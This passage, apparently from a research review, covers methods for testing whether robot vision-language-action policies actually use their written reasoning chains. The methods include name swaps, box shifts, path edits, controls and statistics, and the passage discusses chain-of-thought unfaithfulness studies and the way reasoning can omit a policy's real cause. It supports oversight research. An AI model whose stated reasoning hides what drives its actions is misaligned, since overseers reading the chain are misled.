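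The effect of text edits depends on the task suite, and pooling the suites would hide this difference. When Lee and colleagues gave CoTinyVLA a plan for a different task, success fell from 100% to 35% on LIBERO-Goal and to 75% on LIBERO-Spatial, in 20 episodes per suite.

A better explanation is how the edits were made. Trinh and colleagues replaced every mention of an object on their list, so the original target usually disappeared from the chain. Inverting a claim about an object's identity could leave the object's name elsewhere in the chain, such as in the sentence about the next movement. The policy could then find the right target in the chain as well as in the instruction.

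This would not explain the results with meaningless text. Gibberish did no visible harm in the experiment by Karnik and colleagues (interval −1 to +9 points), but random tokens lowered success by an average of 5.3 points in the experiment by Trinh and colleagues and 11.7 points in the one by Yin and colleagues. The forms of gibberish may have differed, but the pattern suggests that the policy in the null experiment was less sensitive to inserted text of any kind.

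Reinforcement learning could be the reason. Yin and colleagues seem to have run their random-token test on DeepThinkVLA before reinforcement learning, because the score with a full chain matches that version's. One judge labeled 42.8% of DeepThinkVLA's chains as containing an error, and the model's reinforcement learning mainly rewards completing the task. A policy trained this way might learn to ignore its unreliable text, the opposite of what Yin and colleagues intended. But the benchmarks also differ, and nobody has tested the effect of changing only the checkpoint.

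To separate these explanations, an experimenter could apply both the full name swap and the identity inversion to the checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning, using the same LIBERO-Goal episodes. Each replacement should name an object on the table, and the experimenter should record which object the arm goes to. The runs should include a self-splice control. Repeating them with LIBERO-Plus's changes would test the effect of the benchmark.

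If the full swap caused a 20-point drop only in the checkpoint from before reinforcement learning, the difference between checkpoints would explain the conflict. If it caused the same drop in both checkpoints while the inversion had no effect, the consistency of the edit would explain it. With a hundred paired episodes per condition, the interval around a 20-point drop would be roughly 9 points either side, narrow enough to tell the two outcomes apart.

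### Moving a box or a gripper position

Positions allow a more precise test than names, because an experimenter can change a number by a chosen amount and predict the size of the response. Take the table where the carrot is 80 pixels to the left of the gripper. Suppose the policy estimates the carrot's position partly from the box in its text, b, and partly from the image, x. If g is the gripper's position, a simple model of the sideways movement m in one chunk is

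$$m = c\,\big[\,w b + (1 - w)x - g\,\big]$$

The constant c is the share of the remaining distance that the arm covers in a chunk. The weight of the text, w, is 1 if the policy takes the carrot's position entirely from the box and 0 if it ignores the box.

Shifting only the box by δ pixels changes the movement by cwδ. Moving the real carrot and its box together by δ changes the movement by cδ. Dividing the first change by the second gives w. For example, if shifting only the box by 20 pixels changes the movement by 1 pixel, and moving both by 20 pixels changes it by 5, w is 0.2. A real policy may not combine the two sources this simply, and w could fall when the box lies far from any object.

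Testing several shifts in both directions is better than testing a single large one. If the text merely disturbs the policy, the change in movement is unlikely to grow with the size of the shift and reverse with its direction. ECoT also writes the gripper's position, which allows another check. If the policy takes both positions from its text, shifting the written box and gripper position by the same amount should leave the motion unchanged.

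The closest existing evidence comes from an experiment in which Huang and colleagues replaced GraspVLA's whole reasoning chain with one written for a different object. The model followed the new chain, but the boxes and the gripper pose changed together, so the result doesn't separate their effects.

### Drawing a path for MolmoAct

*MolmoAct* (Lee, Duan and colleagues, 2025) introduced a policy that reasons about space without using sentences. The policy first writes 100 tokens that describe the depth of the scene, then up to five points that mark the gripper's planned path across the camera image, and finally the action. The first point is where the gripper is now, and each coordinate is a whole number from 0 to 255.

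A person can steer the robot by drawing a different path. The researchers tested this on a physical arm with a clean bowl and a dirty bowl in front of it. They gave the ambiguous instruction to pick up the bowl, let MolmoAct predict a path to one of them, and then tried to redirect it to the other. Steering with a drawn path scored 75%, 33 points higher than steering with instructions that ten participants worded freely. When steered with instructions, π0-FAST scored 29 points lower than MolmoAct.

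These figures come from 15 trials per model, so an error of 20 points would not be surprising. The paper calls the 75% a success rate, but also says the researchers scored how far the task progressed. The 75% can't be a simple count of successes, because 75% of 15 is 11.25.

The program draws the path onto the camera image rather than inserting it into the reasoning chain. MolmoAct then generates actions A from the altered image I⁺ and the instruction T, using P(A | I⁺, T). In its normal mode, it uses P(A | I, T, d, τ), where I is the plain image, d is the depth tokens and τ is the path that MolmoAct wrote.

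The researchers had also trained MolmoAct to follow drawn paths. These examples made up 38.7% of its overall pre-training mixture, the same share as examples with depth tokens and written paths. The steering test therefore shows that people can redirect MolmoAct with a sketch, which is useful, but not whether the path MolmoAct writes for itself guides its movements.

An experimenter could test whether MolmoAct relies on its written path by keeping the image the same and replacing the points that lead to the clean bowl with points that lead to the dirty one. If it does, the arm should change direction. The experimenter would also have to check the depth tokens, since they could still steer the arm along the original route. A new path might redirect the arm only some of the time, since MolmoAct did not consistently follow the conflicting chains that Huang and colleagues inserted.

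### Fields that help in training

Two studies from 2026 tested which kinds of reasoning improve robot policies. They are useful for choosing which fields to edit, but neither edited a reasoning chain at run time to measure how much the policy relies on it.

*Revisiting Embodied Chain-of-Thought for Generalizable Robot Manipulation* (2026) describes a collection of reasoning chains for nearly 979,000 robot trajectories. The researchers trained separate policies with different fields in their chains and tested them on VLABench, a simulated benchmark that includes unfamiliar objects and indirect instructions. They repeated the comparison after pre-training on chains for the Bridge recordings, with and without reasoning dropout. The table shows the change in success rate, in percentage points, relative to a policy without reasoning.

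| Field in the chain | No pre-training | Bridge pre-training | Bridge pre-training with dropout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subtask | −0.6 | −0.7 | −0.5 |
| Movement phrase | +4.1 | +2.0 | +1.9 |
| Path of points | +4.8 | +1.4 | +3.0 |
| Gripper position | −0.7 | −5.6 | −0.8 |
| Object boxes | −1.4 | −6.1 | −1.0 |
| All fields | +8.2 | +2.5 | +4.0 |

Movement phrases and paths helped, but a subtask alone did not. Boxes and gripper positions were the most harmful after pre-training, which the researchers attribute to noisy labels. The positions in the VLABench training data came from the simulator and were nearly exact. Automatic detectors produced the positions for the Bridge recordings, which often jumped between nearly identical frames.

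The noise may have lowered performance by teaching the network worse features through inconsistent labels, or by leading the policy to write wrong positions at run time and then act on them. Splicing correct boxes from the simulator into the policy's reasoning could distinguish these explanations. If that restored the lost performance, the policy must have been acting on the wrong positions it had written, whereas no change would suggest that the damage probably happened during training.

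The same researchers then built ERVLA, a policy that trains with reasoning chains but writes none when it controls the robot. It succeeded 86.9% of the time on LIBERO-Plus, compared with 70.8% for a version trained without reasoning. On VLABench, the figures were 53.2% and 40.9%. The dropout policies that Chen and colleagues tested also benefit from reasoning in training without relying on a chain at run time.

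Ganai, Luo and colleagues, in *Self-Supervised Bootstrapping of Action-Predictive Embodied Reasoning*, let a model select its own training chains. Their method, R&B-EnCoRe, works in four steps:

1. Foundation models write several possible fields for each recorded action, such as a plan, a list of visible objects and a movement phrase.
2. A policy trains on random combinations of these fields. It learns to write a chain and then an action, and also to write a chain after being given the correct action.
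3. For each recorded action, the policy proposes several chains. The program favours those that make the action more predictable.
4. A new policy trains on the selected chains.

The selection in step 3 uses a weight for each proposed chain R:

$$\text{weight}(R) = \frac{P(R, A \mid V, L)}{Q(R \mid V, L, A)}$$

The numerator is the probability of writing the chain and then the recorded action, without knowing the action in advance. The denominator is the probability of proposing the chain when the action is known. Ganai and colleagues prove that, on average, these weights favour a field if including it brings the model's predicted actions closer to the demonstrator's.

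On LIBERO-90, the method tended to keep movement phrases, gripper positions and subtasks, but it kept lists of visible objects in only about 20% of the chains. The resulting policy succeeded more often than one trained on every field and wrote about half as many tokens.

Both studies' results therefore favour movement phrases but differ on gripper positions. The difference may come from label quality or from what the researchers measured. Ganai and colleagues tested whether a field helps to predict a recorded action alongside other fields, while *Revisiting Embodied Chain-of-Thought for Generalizable Robot Manipulation* measured whether training with that field alone improves success.

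Testing how much a field helps the policy predict a recorded action comes closer to measuring causal reliance than task success does, because it compares the policy's action probabilities with and without the field. But the field may contain information that the policy won't have at run time. For example, "move left" helps predict a leftward action in ECoT's data partly because the label came from the recorded motion. At run time, the policy has to write the phrase from the image and the instruction, so the phrase may add little to what the action decoder can already get from them.

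## How much change counts as evidence

Almost any change to a robot policy's input alters the robot's motion at least slightly. An experimenter therefore needs to decide in advance how to measure the change, which controls to compare it with, and how to interpret the result.

### Four measures and what they miss

Let A be the action chunk that follows the original chain and A′ the chunk that follows the edited one. Each has H timesteps of D numbers, so for DeepThinkVLA H is 10 and D is 7. The scaled distance between the chunks is

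$$d(A, A') = \sqrt{\frac{1}{HD}\sum_{t=1}^{H}\sum_{j=1}^{D}\left(\frac{a'_{tj}-a_{tj}}{\sigma_j}\right)^2}$$

Here σ_j is the standard deviation of the j-th number over the policy's normal runs. Dividing by it keeps numbers on larger scales from dominating the distance. A distance of 0.5 means the numbers typically moved by half their standard deviation.

This distance detects any kind of change, including noise. It can't be negative, so random differences add to its average instead of cancelling out.

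The experimenter can also measure movement in the direction that the edit predicts. Let m(A) be the gripper's total movement over the chunk, and let u be an arrow of length one that points from the original target toward the new one. Then

$$s(A, A') = \big(m(A') - m(A)\big)\cdot u$$

If the edit changes a carrot on the left to a potato on the right, u points right, and a positive s means that the arm went farther right than before. Random differences tend to cancel in the average of s, but so do real effects in opposite directions. When *VLADriveBench* inserted ten copies of "depicts" into each of ORION's answers on the urban route, the planned path grew by only 0.029 m on average. Its length changed by more than 0.1 m at 67.4% of the steps, but these changes largely cancelled because the path was shorter at 35.7% of the steps and longer at 31.7%.

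For the gripper, a simple measure is the share of timesteps at which the open or close command differs:

$$q(A, A') = \frac{1}{H}\sum_{t=1}^{H}\mathbf{1}\left[\,g'_t \neq g_t\,\right]$$

The measure treats a grasp that comes one step late like any other one-step difference. DeepThinkVLA's gripper commands changed in about a fifth of edited chunks, but task success did not clearly change.

The change in task success, S_edited − S_self-splice, is the easiest measure to understand and the least sensitive. If the arm starts toward the potato, gets a new image and turns back to the carrot, the episode still counts as a success.

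### Policies that sample their actions

When a policy draws its actions at random, using the same noise with the original and edited chains can exaggerate how much its overall behaviour changed. Suppose a policy picks the carrot or the potato with equal probability under either chain, and the edit only changes which noise leads to which vegetable. Many matched pairs would then differ greatly, although the robot would still pick each vegetable equally often.

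Comparing whole distributions avoids this. The experimenter samples many chunks with each chain and calculates the energy distance, a standard statistical measure:

$$E = 2\,\mathbb{E}\,[d(X, Y)] - \mathbb{E}\,[d(X, X')] - \mathbb{E}\,[d(Y, Y')]$$

X and X′ are separate chunks from the original chain, and Y and Y′ are separate chunks from the edited one. E is zero if the two distributions are the same and positive if they differ. To see how large E could be by chance, the experimenter can randomly reassign the chunks to the two chains many times and recalculate E each time.

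A policy like ECoT gives a probability for each possible action value, so the experimenter can compare the probabilities before and after an edit. This helps when the policy always picks the most likely value, because an edit might lower the probability of moving left from 0.9 to 0.6 and the arm would still move left.

### The order of comparisons

The comparison starts with the self-splice control. For movement in a predicted direction, subtracting the self-splice difference from the edit's difference removes the normal run from the calculation:

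$$s(A, A_{\text{edit}}) - s(A, A_{\text{self}}) = \big(m(A_{\text{edit}}) - m(A_{\text{self}})\big)\cdot u$$

For distances, the experimenter should measure directly from the self-spliced chunk to the edited one. Subtracting their distances from the normal run can miss a difference, because two chunks can each be 0.3 from that run and lie on opposite sides of it.

Next, the experimenter compares the content edit with a paraphrase and with filler. Finally, the experimenter checks whether the motion matches the edited claim. This check should include the reverse edit, which changes chains that name the potato to name the carrot. A policy that drifts right whenever unfamiliar text disturbs it would seem to follow the first edit, but it would still drift right after the reverse edit and so fail to follow it.

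| Result | What it supports |
|---|---|
| No edit changes the motion more than the self-splice does | No detectable reliance on the text in that scene |
| Paraphrase, filler and content edits change it by similar amounts | Sensitivity to any replacement text |
| Content edits change it more than the controls, but not in the predicted direction | Sensitivity to particular words, without evidence that the policy uses their meaning |
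| Content edits move it in the predicted direction, and reverse edits move it back | Use of the stated content |

### An example with invented numbers

Suppose an experimenter tests two policies on 60 recorded observations of the carrot and the potato, with the instruction "put a vegetable on the plate". Both policies originally chose the carrot. The table gives the average sideways movement per chunk, where positive means to the right, and the average scaled distance from the self-spliced chunk. All the numbers are invented.

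| Chain | Policy A, sideways (mm) | Policy A, distance | Policy B, sideways (mm) | Policy B, distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal run | −30 | 0.03 | −30 | 0.03 |
| Self-splice | −29 | 0 | −29 | 0 |
| Paraphrase | −27 | 0.15 | −14 | 0.85 |
| Dots | −18 | 0.40 | −12 | 0.92 |
| "Potato" in place of "carrot" | +19 | 0.90 | −11 | 0.90 |

The potato edit moved the arm equally far under both policies, so the controls are needed to tell them apart. Compared with the self-splice, the edit moved Policy A's arm 48 mm to the right, the dots moved it 11 mm and the paraphrase 2 mm. The edit moved the arm 37 mm more than the larger control did, and the arm headed for the potato. Policy A appears to use the target in its text, and a reverse edit could confirm this.

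Policy B's arm shifted 18 mm to the right when the reasoning was edited, but it also shifted 17 mm when dots replaced the reasoning and 15 mm when a paraphrase did. The arm still moved left in every case, but more slowly. Any replacement text seems to disturb the policy.

### Fixing a threshold before the run

Whether 37 mm is enough depends on the task. A shift of 5 mm hardly matters while an arm crosses a table, but it could make a gripper miss a drawer handle. No single threshold would suit every robot, so the experimenter has to set one for each test:

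1. Run the self-splice and paraphrase controls on a separate set of observations, to find out how much the motion varies when it shouldn't.
2. Choose the smallest change that would matter for the task, in physical units, and check that it is well above that variation.
3. Estimate how many scenes the test needs to detect a change of that size.
4. Write down the main comparison, the threshold and the interpretation of each possible result, then run the test.

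In the example, the experimenter might require the edit to move the arm at least 20 mm farther right than either control does, because after a smaller shift the arm would still be heading for the carrot.

The threshold can change the headline figure. In its tables, *VLADriveBench* reports that the origbrake text shortened ORION's urban path by more than 0.1 m at 67.9% of steps. The main text gives 81.9%, apparently because it counts any shortening. The 0.1 m threshold is at least 50 times the difference that splicing alone produced in ORION's path, so noise from the splice can't explain either figure.

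The failed prediction by Trinh and colleagues shows why it helps to commit to an interpretation in advance. Without that prediction, they might have read the improvement on every task as evidence that the chain carries nearly all the information about the target.

They had also planned to check whether the effect was larger in tasks where the image left more doubt about the target. Their measure of doubt was the number of objects in the scene of the same category as the target. Before calculating any correlation, they noticed that this number was constant within three of the four LIBERO suites, so their forty tasks would have amounted to about four data points. They dropped the analysis and did not look for another measure, because trying measures until one correlated would have defeated the purpose of planning the analysis in advance.

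### The recovered fraction

The object-swap experiment allows another summary, the share of lost success that a correct chain restores. Let S_normal be the success rate with both texts correct, S_wrong the rate with a wrong instruction and the chain written from it, and S_restored the rate with the same wrong instruction and a correct chain. The recovered fraction is

$$F = \frac{S_{\text{restored}} - S_{\text{wrong}}}{S_{\text{normal}} - S_{\text{wrong}}} = \frac{59.3 - 11.5}{97.3 - 11.5} = \frac{47.8}{85.8} \approx 56\%$$

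The chain's effect depends on what the instruction says, so the 56% is not a fixed share of the decision that happens in the chain. In the same experiment, a wrong chain paired with a correct instruction lowered success by 20.8 points, which is 24% of 85.8.

In an extreme case, a policy would succeed if either the chain or the instruction were correct and fail if both were wrong. Starting with both corrupted, restoring either one would recover 100% of the loss, so the two shares would add up to 200%. Corrupting only one would cause no loss, so the shares measured that way would add up to zero.

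The two figures for DeepThinkVLA average 40%, but that applies to neither situation. The two wrong chains were also made in different ways. A program swapped the names in one, and the policy wrote the other from a wrong instruction.

The fraction also varies greatly by task, with 93% for putting the cream cheese in the bowl and 11% for putting the wine bottle on the rack. F usefully describes how well a correct chain repairs a particular kind of error on particular tasks, but it can't be applied to another policy, another error or even another set of tasks in the same scene.

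### Tasks, episodes and seeds

If a study runs K tasks with n episodes each, the uncertainty in its average effect has two sources:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar{\Delta}) = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{task}}}{K} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{episode}}}{Kn}$$

The first term comes from real differences between tasks, and the second from chance differences between episodes of the same task. Running more episodes shrinks only the second, so to generalise to new tasks, the experimenter needs to test more tasks.

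The confidence interval around Trinh and colleagues' gain of 47.8 points depends heavily on whether episodes or tasks are the unit of analysis. Treating the 600 episodes in each condition as independent would give a 95% interval of about 43 to 52 points. Their own interval, computed by resampling the ten tasks, is 31.7 to 63.8. They warn that such intervals tend to be too narrow with only ten tasks, and a standard t-interval from the same ten gains is wider, at about 29 to 67. The episode-based interval would be reasonable for a claim about those ten tasks, but not about similar tasks in general.

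The p-value of 1/1024 is also calculated from the ten tasks. The Wilcoxon test ranks the ten changes by size and adds up the ranks of the improvements. The sum reaches its maximum of 1 + 2 + … + 10 = 55 only when every task improves, which is one of 1,024 possible patterns of gains and losses. An improvement of one point on every task would have given the same p-value, so the size of the effect needs its own interval. With only four tasks, the smallest possible p-value would be 1/16, too large for the usual 5% level.

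In the driving tests, the unit of analysis was often a random seed. *VLADriveBench* reports a p-value of 8.0 × 10⁻¹⁰ for the effect of the stopped-car text on Alpamayo 1.5, based on seven seeds on one urban road. A p-value this small depends on assumptions about how the effect varies between seeds, because a test that used only the direction of each seed's effect could not give a p-value below 1/128. More importantly, the result shows that the decoder's random noise doesn't explain the effect on that road, but it provides little evidence about other roads, although a second road gave a similar result.

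### When an edit seems to do nothing

A confidence interval that includes zero doesn't show that an edit had no effect, because the experiment may have been too small to detect one. To support a null result, the experimenter can choose a margin ε before the run and conclude that any effect is smaller than ε only if the whole interval lies between −ε and +ε. Statisticians call this an equivalence test, and they normally use a 90% interval for a test at the 5% level.

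Karnik and colleagues reported 95% intervals, which make the test slightly stricter. Inverting the object identity in DeepThinkVLA's chains changed success by between −5 and +7 points. This supports the claim that any effect is no larger than 10 points, but not that it is no larger than 5.

When the same episodes run with and without the edit, the number needed depends on how often the outcome flips. If f is the share of episodes that flip in either direction, and the average effect is near zero, the 95% interval extends on each side by about

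$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{f}{n}}$$

In one steering experiment, 145 of 1,509 episodes (9.6%) flipped. At that rate, the 95% confidence interval is about ±6 percentage points with 100 episodes and about ±2 with 1,000. Ruling out a 3-point effect would therefore take close to 1,000 paired episodes.

A measure of motion can give a tighter bound with fewer episodes. In the same 100 episodes, every interval for the change in how close the gripper came to the target lay between −2.8 and +1.5 mm, so none of the edits had a large average effect on the approach. The edits could still have moved the gripper closer in some chunks and farther away in others, since opposite changes cancel out in an average.

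### How small differences grow

An effect in closed loop also depends on how well the policy corrects its own errors. Suppose an edit shifts the arm by δ at every query, and a share r of the existing deviation remains at the next one. After K queries, the deviation is

$$e_K = \delta\,(1 + r + r^2 + \dots + r^{K-1})$$

If the text has the same immediate effect in each case, a 2 mm shift at every query, the deviation after ten queries is about 4 mm when the policy corrects half of it each time (r = 0.5), 20 mm when it corrects nothing (r = 1) and 52 mm when each deviation makes the next one worse (r = 1.2).

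In *VLADriveBench*, Alpamayo 1.5's response to the stopped-car text grew in a similar way. The text shortened a single plan by 0.391 m over 2 seconds. When the researchers inserted it at every step, the car was 2.1 m behind the normal run after 2 seconds, 10.2 m after 4 and 20.1 m after 5.9. A car that keeps braking harder than another falls behind roughly in proportion to the square of the time, so although the final gap is about 50 times the change in a single plan, this doesn't mean the policy relied on its text 50 times as much.

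An effect can also change direction between individual plans and closed-loop driving. On the urban route, the text telling ORION to accelerate lengthened its individual plans but slightly lowered its average speed in closed loop.

Differences unrelated to the text also grow. When Trinh and colleagues rebuilt their software and repeated 200 episodes with correct texts, 3 outcomes changed. With wrong instructions, 9 of 200 (4.5%) changed, and the success rate on individual tasks moved by as much as 10 points, although the average moved by only 0.5. Since a software change can flip 4.5% of outcomes, the 9.6% that flipped after steering DeepThinkVLA's text should be interpreted with caution. If everything else was the same, the steered text must have started those changes, but many of the flips may have come from tiny shifts in motion that grew, rather than from the policy using the corrected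 claims. The threshold for a closed-loop test should therefore come from closed-loop controls.

### Why agreement is not enough

A robot's written reasoning can agree with its motion without either depending on the other. ORION's text agreed closely with its driving, yet commands to stop made it speed up. Checking whether a robot does what it wrote is still useful for catching failures, and it is easier than editing the text.

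Wu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Do What You Say*, describe a method that produces agreement by selection. Their policy writes a plan that lists the steps, what it has done and what it needs to do next. The method, SEAL, then works as follows:

1. The policy generates up to ten candidate action sequences for the current step of the plan.
2. A simulator predicts the outcome of each sequence.
3. A vision-language model, GPT-4o, compares the predicted final image with the plan.
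4. The robot carries out the first sequence that the model judges to have fulfilled the plan.

SEAL succeeded 94% to 97% of the time on long LIBERO tasks like those in its training data. When the researchers changed the camera viewpoint and background, it succeeded 45% of the time, over 17 percentage points more than the next-best method. Raising the number of candidates from one to ten added 15 points on new combinations of familiar tasks.

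None of this requires the policy to use its plan when it generates actions. Suppose it ignores the plan completely, and each candidate happens to match the plan with probability 0.2. If the candidates are independent and the judge makes no mistakes, the chance that at least one of ten matches is

$$1 - (1 - 0.2)^{10} \approx 0.89$$

The robot would then do what it wrote 89% of the time. SEAL's own policy probably uses its plan to some extent, because it was trained to generate actions from plans, but agreement measured after selection can't show how much.

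An edit test on the complete system would have a similar problem. If an experimenter changed the plan from the carrot to the potato, the judge would accept sequences that reach the potato. The robot's motion would then depend on the text, but possibly only through the judge. To test the policy itself, the experimenter has to turn off the selection and compare the candidate sequences the policy generates under each plan.

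Wu and colleagues define a gap in faithfulness as a mismatch between the written plan and the physical outcome. This differs from a lack of causal reliance on the plan. If a robot reaches for the soup because its plan names the soup, but then drops it, the outcome doesn't match the plan even though the robot may rely heavily on its text.

### Do the scores just measure accuracy?

Work on text models raises doubts about this kind of measurement. Lanham and colleagues' simplest measure was how often a model's answer changed when it wrote a chain of thought. Bentham, Stringham and Marasović (2024) tested the same idea on three families of open models in *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*. They measured unfaithfulness as U, the share of questions on which the answer stayed the same.

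Some weak models favoured one letter in multiple-choice questions, so their answers stayed the same whatever they wrote. To correct for this, Bentham and colleagues shuffled the answer choices, measured how often the model chose the same letter again without a chain of reasoning (N), and divided the original score, U, by N. The original score had almost no relation to accuracy (R² = 0.025), but the corrected score had a strong one (R² = 0.74), with more accurate models looking less faithful. They cautioned against using such scores to measure faithfulness.

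Part of this correlation follows from the correction itself. On questions with four choices, a model that is always right, with or without a chain, has U = 1. Shuffling leaves the right answer at the same letter only a quarter of the time, so N = 0.25 and the corrected score is 4. A model that guesses at random has U = 0.25 and N = 0.25, so it scores 1. A model that always answers "A" also scores 1. The corrected score therefore tends to rise with accuracy, regardless of how the models use their chains.

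Later studies disagree about whether accuracy and faithfulness are linked. *FaithCoT-Bench* (2025) found that higher accuracy doesn't necessarily come with better faithfulness. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) found no consistently clear association between its unfaithfulness scores and whether answers were correct, although its score for the final answer rose with the model's uncertainty about that answer. But in *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness*, Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi (2026) found that knowing only that an answer was wrong identified unfaithful chains at least as well as any specialised metric they tested. Scores from a standard metric that removes reasoning steps even tended to run opposite to human labels.

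The underlying problem also arises with robots when the measure is task success, because high success rates leave little room for a difference to appear. DeepThinkVLA succeeded on 96.8% of ordinary LIBERO episodes with its chain and 96.5% without it. If both figures came from the same episodes, at least 96.8 + 96.5 − 100 = 93.3% of the outcomes must have matched, however much the robot's motion changed.

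Testing for a predicted motion largely avoids this problem. If the written reasoning names the wrong object and the policy follows that reasoning, the robot fails the original task, so high accuracy can't produce the result. Scenes where the image and instruction don't determine which object is the target also help, because the robot can succeed with either object.

### Unfamiliar text

Some scores for text models don't distinguish reliance on a chain from confusion caused by unfamiliar text. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) uses one that counts a chain as faithful if replacing its text with an ellipsis changes the answer. By that rule, ORION's chain would count as faithful at many steps, because filler changes its path.

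The paper uses a single ellipsis because earlier work found that filler without repetition gives more reliable measurements. For a robot, it makes sense to try both a single ellipsis and repeated filler, because a single ellipsis also changes the length of the text.

Better defences are to insert a chain that the policy itself wrote, as in the experiment with conflicting texts, and to check whether the robot moves toward the named object. Unfamiliar wording can also hide a policy's reliance on its reasoning. A policy might ignore "turn the knob on the cream cheese" and still follow a wrong claim that sounds normal, so natural edits are as important for interpreting a null result as a positive one.

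### Causes that the chain leaves out

A policy can pass every edit test even if its written reasoning omits part of the reason for its action. Suppose it always chooses the vegetable on the left, because most of its training examples had the target there. The carrot is on the left, so it writes "move to the carrot", and the arm follows. When an experimenter changes the text to the potato, the arm goes to the potato. The motion depends on the written reasoning, but that reasoning doesn't mention the bias that led the policy to choose the carrot.

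The edit test begins after the policy has written its chain, so it can't show why the policy wrote that chain. To find the preference, the experimenter would have to change the image, for example by switching the two vegetables, and let the policy write a new chain. *Embodied Interpretability* describes a related method for robot policies. The method masks parts of the image to estimate how much each part influences the predicted action, then calculates how much of that influence comes from irrelevant details. Policies that relied more on irrelevant details did worse in new environments.

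An experimenter could run such a test twice, once with the original chain held fixed and once with the policy writing a new chain for each masked image. Regions that matter in the first run affect the motion directly, while those that matter only in the second affect it through the text. Foutter and colleagues' strict definition of faithfulness would allow no direct effect, but a robot arm needs some to close its gripper in the right place. A direct effect on which object the arm chooses would be more worrying, because a person who read the chain would have no way to know about it.
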